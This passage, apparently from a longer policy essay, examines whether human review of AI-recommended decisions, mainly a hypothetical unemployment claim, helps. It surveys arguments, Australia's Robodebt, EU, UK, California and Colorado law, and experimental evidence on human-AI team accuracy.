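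The argument for a human listener has also lost some force since 2020. Huq was writing mainly about tools that make predictions from a fixed set of inputs. An AI system that reads a whole file can consider a letter that the claimant added without being asked. The caseworker's remaining advantage is the authority to act on an unusual reason, and the office could reserve human review for claimants who have such a reason.

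### Being judged only by a machine

Some people would object to a machine making the decision even if it took every reason into account. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that those who want machines to replace flawed human judges don't fully account for them. If they are right, evidence that caseworkers are biased is a reason to get better caseworkers, but doesn't by itself show that a machine should do the job.

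One version of the objection is that a machine judges someone as a member of a group. Huq explores this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, assumes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it is blue because she can see it. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief would change if the screen were a different colour. Similarly, an AI system might recommend refusal because most people who leave warehouse jobs in December leave by choice. It would make the same recommendation whatever had happened to this man.

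Huq thinks this kind of evidence is fine for predictions. He sees more of a problem when the state uses it to assign responsibility for something in the past, as the claim "he left by choice" does. But he adds that a machine can use evidence about the individual and that people often rely on generalisations. That seems right, so the claimant's complaint is about the evidence, whether a person or a machine weighs it.

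The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, whom Huq cites, makes a deeper version of the argument. Allan argues that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it treats them as morally responsible equals, and that treating them this way requires letting them take part in decisions about them. Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response, and says only that he isn't persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in this way.

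Huq's main answer is that human decisions can be humiliating. A claimant may have to expose his failings to a powerful stranger who ranks him in a hurry and perhaps dislikes him. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, a stigmatised group, might find a machine easier to face, and notes that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, said they didn't feel judged. He says himself that this is only suggestive, and those users chose to talk to a chatbot. A claimant might also find a hearing painful and still want one.

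Still, Allan's argument gives little support for the caseworker's check, because the claimant takes no part in it. If respect requires participation, the office owes him the option of a hearing.

### A decision that people can challenge

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the US constitutional guarantee of notice and some kind of hearing. They want this right in addition to regulation of whole systems, whereas Huq expects audits and testing to make individual review largely unnecessary. Kaminski and Urban also start with the claimant, while research on oversight usually focuses more on how well the operator judges than on the person affected, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) complains.

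An explanation alone isn't enough for this purpose. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which an organisation explains its decisions but gives nobody the power to verify or change them. The warehouse worker needs to know why the office refused him, but he also needs someone who can reverse the refusal.

Huq objects that wealth, education and class will probably influence who appeals. A check on every claim protects people who never complain, but only by correcting their decisions, so that benefit is a matter of accuracy. If the check corrects nothing, as this section supposes, an appeal offers more, because the claimant can present his reasons and get an answer from a person who can change the result. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a related conclusion about European law. He argues that the right has secured neither accuracy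 nor dignity, and proposes other ways to involve people before, after and above the loop.

Public opinion might still create a right that philosophers can't fully justify. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights by moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. The surveys suggest that a right to a human decision could attract that support, at least for now. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time demand AI ones. Support for a right to challenge decisions would be less likely to fade, because people will want to dispute wrong decisions whether a human or an AI made them.

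### What Australia lost with Robodebt

Compliance officers at Australia's welfare agency used to investigate each suspected overpayment by hand, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). An automated scheme that people came to call Robodebt replaced this work on a large scale. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the system divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, it raised a debt.

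Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, although she had truthfully reported earning nothing. About 526,000 people received debt notices.

Robodebt applied fixed rules and was not AI in the usual sense, but it shows what can be lost when no person reviews a decision. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, found no meaningful human intervention in calculating the debts or notifying people of them. Nobody had to ask the woman when she had worked. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters also didn't explain the basis of the debts,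 so people could hardly challenge them. The state would have wronged these people even if every debt had been correct, because it demanded money without giving its reasons.

Automation also removed a limit on how many people an agency could pursue. Huq concedes that machine decisions make it cheaper for the state to use its power and that requiring a human decision slows it down, though he doubts that an individual right to one is the best way to do that. An agency that needs an officer to decide every debt can't pursue half a million people without hiring a lot of officers, some of whom might object.

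But a human check might not have stopped Robodebt. The averaging method broke social security law, and officers told to apply it might have confirmed the unlawful debts. People designed the scheme and kept it going. In its response, the Australian Government quotes Commissioner Holmes, who led the inquiry, on what "venality, incompetence and cowardice" can do.

Appeals didn't stop Robodebt. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme ran until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People who won had been heard, but the agency kept sending the same letters to everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. An appeal can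 give one claimant a fair hearing, but it protects other people only if the agency has to change its system when it loses.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that staff speak to a person before removing a vulnerability marker from their file, and that the marker never expire automatically. The conversation gives the person a chance to be heard.

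## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Laws on automated decisions put almost no duties on the caseworker. They bind the office that employs her and the company that supplies the AI system. Data protection law in the European Union, the UK and California restricts or regulates decisions that a machine makes alone, so an office needs to know whether its caseworker does enough for the decision to count as human. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems whether a person or the machine makes the final decision, and it lists what the overseer must be able to do. None of these laws sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that the reviewer must catch.

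### Europe's limit on purely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22, quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone unemployment benefit clearly has a legal effect.

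An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

The largest recent penalty was for decisions that no human had reviewed. The ride-hailing company Uber automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)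 quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

Article 22 is harder to apply when a person takes part but follows the machine. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted, the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

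The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, but the reasoning seems to fit the benefits office too. If caseworkers confirm nearly every refusal that the AI system recommends, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. However, the judges didn't specify what counts as "strongly". A caseworker may also follow nearly every recommendation because she has checked them and found them correct.

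Regulators will soon have more cases. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the topic of its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, and a system that a public authority uses to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits is on the list. Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

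- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. The supplier would have to tell the office that the system sometimes skips scanned letters, for example.
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The act names this risk particularly for systems that make recommendations to a human decision-maker.
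- interpret the output correctly. If the page gives a refusal "87% confidence", the caseworker needs to know what the 87% measures.
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

These are duties to make oversight possible. A caseworker can watch a provider's training video about automation bias, be aware of the bias, and still accept a wrong summary.

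Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person caught 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, only 16% of wrong matches would get past both. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the benefit is probably smaller. The EU or a member state can by law waive the rule where it considers two checks disproportionate, but only for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

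Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An office that tells a junior clerk to check recommendations but requires a manager's permission for every override would struggle to show that the clerk has authority. The article doesn't specify how much time reviewers must have for each case. An office could argue that it had trained its caseworkers and given them the power to override, and that it was free to set their workload. A regulator could answer that support includes enough time to do the job.

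None of this binds the benefits office yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, which include benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a listed system already on the market in December 2027 is exempt unless it is substantially modified, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A benefits office that buys its system in November 2027 and makes no substantial changes could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR matters more.

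### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). The regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. Most organisations may now automate significant decisions if they tell people about each decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

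Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A fully automated decision can rely on such data, even partly, only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law. If the office fully automates its decision on the warehouse worker's claim and the system uses his doctor's letter, the office must meet one of these two conditions.

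The 2025 act also put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there was none. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from March 2026, explains what the regulator thinks the phrase means. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome
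- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- weigh the relevant data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data isn't enough either. An engineer who built the system months earlier couldn't have considered this particular claimant, and a clerk who enters the claimant's wages doesn't decide anything. The office should also record how the reviewer took part.

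In one example from the guidance, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement, and the manager doesn't have to disagree with the system to show that she made the decision.

The draft also separates human involvement from human intervention, and the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains the difference. Involvement comes before the decision takes effect and determines whether it was solely automated. Intervention comes afterwards, when someone asks for a human to reconsider a solely automated decision. The office that made the decision must respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. The person reconsidering the decision needs the original facts and any new evidence from the claimant, including the doctor's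 letter if the claimant sends it in.

If the caseworker is meaningfully involved, the decision falls outside the ADM rules, and the claimant loses the rights to intervention and contest that those rules provide. He can still use the ordinary benefits appeal, but an applicant for a private-sector job usually has no such appeal. If a meaningfully involved reviewer makes a mistake, the applicant could therefore have fewer ways to correct it than if the employer had openly automated the decision.

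This guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still described the ADM guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and ADM is supposed to follow. The definition of a solely automated decision is already law, but the five criteria could still change.

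### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The regulator had already gathered evidence on how reviewers work in recruitment from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Recruitment Rewired*). Most of these employers believed that their software only supported decisions by people. Their hiring managers looked at applicants' scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who would go through to the next stage.

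The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers with many applications often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants ranked near the bottom. In its example, a manager uses software that marks each applicant red, amber or green. She is trained to review everyone, but she reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO would treat the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button each time.

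So one hiring round can include both human and automated decisions, and the applicants who most need someone to notice a mistake are the least likely to get a human decision. The same could easily happen in a benefits office that sorted claims by the AI system's confidence and let caseworkers start with the low-confidence ones.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. Evidence from thirty-odd employers can't show what share of all British employers do this, and the regulator inferred what managers did partly from how the process worked. The finding is still useful because it shows how an organisation can sincerely but wrongly believe that it has a human in the loop. Some employers don't try to have one. The regulator cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company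 that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

It gave employers the choice to either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Many may find the second option cheaper, and the 2025 act makes it lawful in more cases.

### California, Colorado and the insurer's doctors

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so states have written their own rules. American health insurance provides one of the clearest examples of a human check in name only. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica, draws on internal records from Cigna, a large insurer. It reports that software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses on the company's list, and a Cigna doctor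 signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the software sped up payment for routine screenings.

The software used simple matching rather than modern AI. A doctor approved every denial, so the process would have satisfied a law that required only a doctor's signature.

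California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires more. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI system or other software tool, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer can still approve claims automatically, so the act routes only potential denials, delays and changes to a human. It doesn't set a minimum time for the review, but a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a file would find it hard to claim that she had considered the patient's history.

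California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decision-making, which cover significant decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. A business that uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making must tell people beforehand, explain the result on request and usually let them opt out. In some cases, it can offer an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision instead of an opt-out. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

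The rules don't apply where a human is sufficiently involved, and they define sufficient involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The person must know how to interpret the output, must review it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover a state benefits office, but they may cover the office's private suppliers, as well as employers elsewhere in the state.

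Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and carry out impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, before the main duties took effect, the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision about a consumer. This differs from Europe, because a caseworker who considers a recommendation carefully may still be materially influenced by it, so human review doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the law.

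Colorado's replacement AI law also includes human review and reconsideration, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The law's disclosure duties focus on adverse outcomes, which Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes as decisions that materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity or service, or give them materially worse terms.

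The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden notes that this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules by then. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is also challenging the law in court. LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company will file only once the rules are final. So the law could take effect in January while enforcement is still suspended.

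### Two caseworkers

Suppose two caseworkers handle claims like the warehouse worker's. The first sees the one-page summary, has ten seconds per claim and confirms nearly everything. The second has half an hour, the full forty-page file and training on the system's weaknesses, and can change the result without asking anyone. The table shows how each would probably fare under the four sets of rules, supposing they all applied to the office.

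| Rule | Ten seconds, summary only | Half an hour, file and authority |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling | Probably a solely automated decision | A human decision |
| AI Act, once its duties apply | Doubtful: she may have authority on paper but lacks support | Meets the deployer's duty |
| UK draft criteria | Fails: she can't weigh the relevant data | Meets all five |
| California's privacy rules | Fails: she reviews nothing beyond the output | Human involvement |

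In a seven-hour day, the first caseworker could get through 2,520 claims and the second 14. An office that switched from the first pace to the second would need 180 times as many caseworkers to handle the same number of claims, so it has a strong incentive to look for a pace in between. The laws give little guidance on whether three minutes per claim would be enough.

A review can also pass the test and still reach the wrong decision. The second caseworker could read page 31, fail to connect the doctor's letter with the rule on good cause, and confirm the refusal. She would still have been meaningfully involved in the legal sense. The UK draft describes the data she should consider as the data "on which the decision was based". Read literally, that excludes the letter if the AI system ignored it. The regulator probably didn't intend to excuse her from looking further, since in its example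 of good practice a recruiter consults CVs as well as the software's output. California's wording, "any other information that is relevant", covers the letter more clearly.

### Do these laws ask for something people can't do?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidance documents and other official policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches fail because they assume reviewers can reliably find and correct an algorithm's errors, but most of the studies he cites suggest that reviewers can't.

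A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get round by adding somebody to click "confirm". A right to human intervention afterwards has the usual weaknesses of an appeal. Giving the reviewer discretion doesn't solve the problem if she overrides recommendations that were right. The seven policies that call for meaningful input go further, but Green found that none of them defined it precisely. They expected reviewers to be able to disagree with the system, to understand it and to avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that being able to disagree doesn't improve decisions, and that understanding the system and avoiding over-reliance are very hard to achieve.

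The UK ICO's draft criteria partly address the complaint about definitions, since an employer can now compare its process with a list. They don't address the complaint about evidence, because they describe the conditions in which a person reviews a decision, and an office could meet all of them without finding out how many errors its caseworkers catch.

Green also criticises guidance that treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is automated. He thinks an office should improve or stop using a system that people regularly need to override. Also, if a system gets 98% of claims right, a perfect caseworker would confirm 98% of its recommendations, so her agreement rate doesn't distinguish her from someone who never opens the file.

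Green also argues that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that such a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it must be good enough to do so. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

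He finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, even though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did do poor work, but the department's leaders had chosen the system, and a rule that made the officers responsible for checking it also gave their leaders someone to blame. The law thus helped create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

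### Justify the system first

Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it.

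Unemployment claims fall between these extremes. Calculating a weekly payment from a payslip needs very little discretion, but deciding whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job may need a lot. Under Green's scheme, the office might automate the calculation. Caseworkers would start out deciding good cause themselves, and the office would add the AI system only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

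The agency would also have to test the person and the algorithm together. Green proposes starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, because these are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the staff who would use the system. The agency would monitor the system once it is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan after the testing. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval after a public meeting.

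Under the AI Act, a public body will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for human oversight before first using the system. It won't have to show that the arrangements work or hold a public vote.

Green accepts that better training and design will probably make reviewers somewhat more reliable, but doubts that they could improve enough. He adds that even a perfect reviewer wouldn't make an unjust system just. For example, if a government shouldn't be predicting which families will neglect their children, having a reviewer correct the predictions doesn't solve the problem.

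The best reply is that an unreliable check can still be worth having. In the invented office from earlier, the AI system gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Caseworkers who corrected only 30 of those errors would still reduce the total if they wrongly changed fewer than 30 of the 900 correct recommendations. Green gives evidence that people often override algorithms badly, which suggests that some offices would fail this test. But he also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, so a general finding about reviewers can't settle whether a particular office's check does more good than harm.

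His objection to human oversight also applies to his own proposal. He offers little evidence that councils or members of the public can judge an algorithm well, and admits that getting the public to participate effectively is still an open problem. Councillors could approve a system that is 98% accurate and never learn that it skips scanned letters. Their approval also wouldn't help the warehouse worker, whose claim depends on someone reading page 31 this week.

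Green would still allow human reviewers, but he wants an agency that relies on one to show first that the reviewer improves its decisions. The reply doesn't refute this part of his argument. If a poor check can be worth having in one office and harmful in another, each office has to measure whether its own check helps.

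## Does a human check make decisions more accurate?

A human check can reduce errors or add to them, depending on the AI system and the reviewer. In experiments, people usually perform better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually perform worse than the better of the two alone.

### The break-even point

Suppose the caseworkers correct half of the AI system's errors (*c* = 50%) and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct recommendations (*f* = 2%). If the system gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, they correct 50 of these and miss 50. They also wrongly overturn 18 of the other 900, which leaves 50 + 18 = 68 wrong decisions. The table shows what happens if the system improves while *c* and *f* stay the same, with figures rounded to whole claims.

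| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

When 20 recommendations are wrong, the check adds about ten wrong decisions. The caseworkers are no worse at their job than before, but they have fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct recommendations to overturn by mistake.

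The check breaks even when the errors caught equal the errors introduced, so *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for the AI system's error rate gives

*e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*)

which here is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. Below that rate, the office would make fewer errors by sending out the recommendations unchecked. For the check to help when the system gets only 20 claims in 1,000 wrong, the caseworkers would have to either catch more than 98% of the errors or halve their false-override rate to about 1%. Halving it sounds much easier.

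In other words, if every claim ends in either award or refusal, the check reduces errors when more than half of the caseworkers' changes are right. About three-quarters of their changes are right when 100 recommendations are wrong, but only a third are when 20 are wrong. An office can therefore find out whether its check reduces errors by having an experienced colleague decide a sample of the changed claims again from the full file. It doesn't need to know how many errors its caseworkers miss.

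The comparison so far counts every error equally. But the ten errors the reviewer catches could be wrongful refusals, and the twenty the reviewer introduces could be small overpayments. In that case, the check is worth having if a refusal does more than about twice as much harm as an overpayment, which it very likely does.

The calculation also assumes that *c* and *f* stay fixed while the system improves. Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters given a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance. If a very good system has the opposite effect on caseworkers, their catch rate *c* will fall just as errors become rare. But they may also change fewer recommendations, so that *f* falls too. If they stop changing recommendations altogether, the review has no effect on accuracy, though the office still pays for it.

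### People with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of experiments that compared people working alone with people working with generative AI. Their October 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, so the analysis converts each result into a common unit, Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a small correction for small samples. If caseworkers working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means those working with AI average 75.

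People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But an office that already has an AI system needs to know whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that tested this. In those, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, with a *g* of −0.35.

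Part of that loss may come from how it is measured. If a person and an AI system are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any experiment, and comparing their combined performance with the winner's makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. The loss also depends on which experiments are included. It shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments.

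The three researchers had found much the same in 2024, when they analysed 370 results that mostly involved older, non-generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the break-even calculation, since a stronger AI leaves the person fewer errors to correct. It is also a bad sign for human review in general, because AI has improved enormously relative to caseworkers since those experiments.

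Dividing the work between the person and the AI may work better than having the person check the AI's output. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons. A caseworker who checks a recommendation mostly repeats what the system has done. She might add more if the system worked out the weekly payment and she decided whether the claimant had good cause to leave. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as an idea to test. They looked at many such factors without correcting for how many they tested, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

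AI agents did nearly all the work on the analysis. They followed citations from an initial set of papers to 15,495 records, selected 2,403 based on their titles and abstracts, read the papers they could obtain, and extracted the numbers. At each stage, the researchers checked 30 papers and had a model from a different company audit 30 decisions. The model agreed with 90% of the choices made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes among the extracted results. That is reassuring about the extracted numbers, but the samples are too small to show how many eligible papers the agents missed.

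The wide variation in results is a bigger problem for the benefits office. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that over 90% of it reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result in any one workplace. Small experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

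### Doctors with a language model

Medicine has some of the clearest trials, though the best-known ones tested models that are now several generations old. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in October 2024, 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

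A second trial by many of the same researchers, published in 2025, had a better result. It tested 92 doctors on how to manage patients' care, and those given GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. However, the doctors with GPT-4 did only about as well as GPT-4 alone, so their input did not measurably improve on the model's answers.

Neither trial tested a check in the strict sense, because the doctors could ask the model whatever they liked, whereas the caseworker receives a finished recommendation and must confirm or correct it. The cases were also written descriptions, so the doctors lost the advantage of examining the patient.

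A reviewer's skill may also change over the years, which a short trial can't show. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses an observational study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI that helps to spot growths, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. If the effect is real, a catch rate that an office measures in the first month will overstate how much its reviewers catch by the third year.

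### Judges with a risk score

Laboratory volunteers may take less care than people whose decisions have consequences. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a decision aid on real cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, this was the first randomised field trial of such a tool's effect on judicial decisions.

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or be arrested again. It is far simpler than current AI. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature, with no deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered the cases in order and gave the judge the tool's printout only for even-numbered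 cases.

A judge's errors are hard to count in such a trial because, when she requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the randomisation to get round this. Because the printouts were assigned more or less by chance, both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. The judge either releases such a person or requires bail unnecessarily. So if she releases ten more of them when she has the printout, she must have required unnecessary bail for ten fewer. The researchers can therefore calculate how much the printout changed the number of errors she made, but not the total.

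The analysis covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The printout made the judge agree with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but it didn't reliably change her error rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse, because it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The human check in Dane County therefore improved on the recommendations, but the judge would have done about as well without them. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this is error detection without synergy.

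Whether the judge or the formula did better depends on how one weighs the errors. With missed court dates as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge alone was better than the formula alone if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed court. At lower ratios, the data didn't show that either was better. They also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. Like the formula, it required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. This is weak evidence about how a current model would do, especially one that could read the whole case file.

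*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results, which also showed little effect on outcomes. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the judge had the printout and 58% when she didn't. Yet the share of people arrested again was 28% with the printout and 27% without, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues think the scores didn't separate high from low risk very well. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people, in which case even perfect recommendations could hardly have reduced crime. A benefits office doesn't have this second problem, because a correct award helps the claimant regardless of what he does next.

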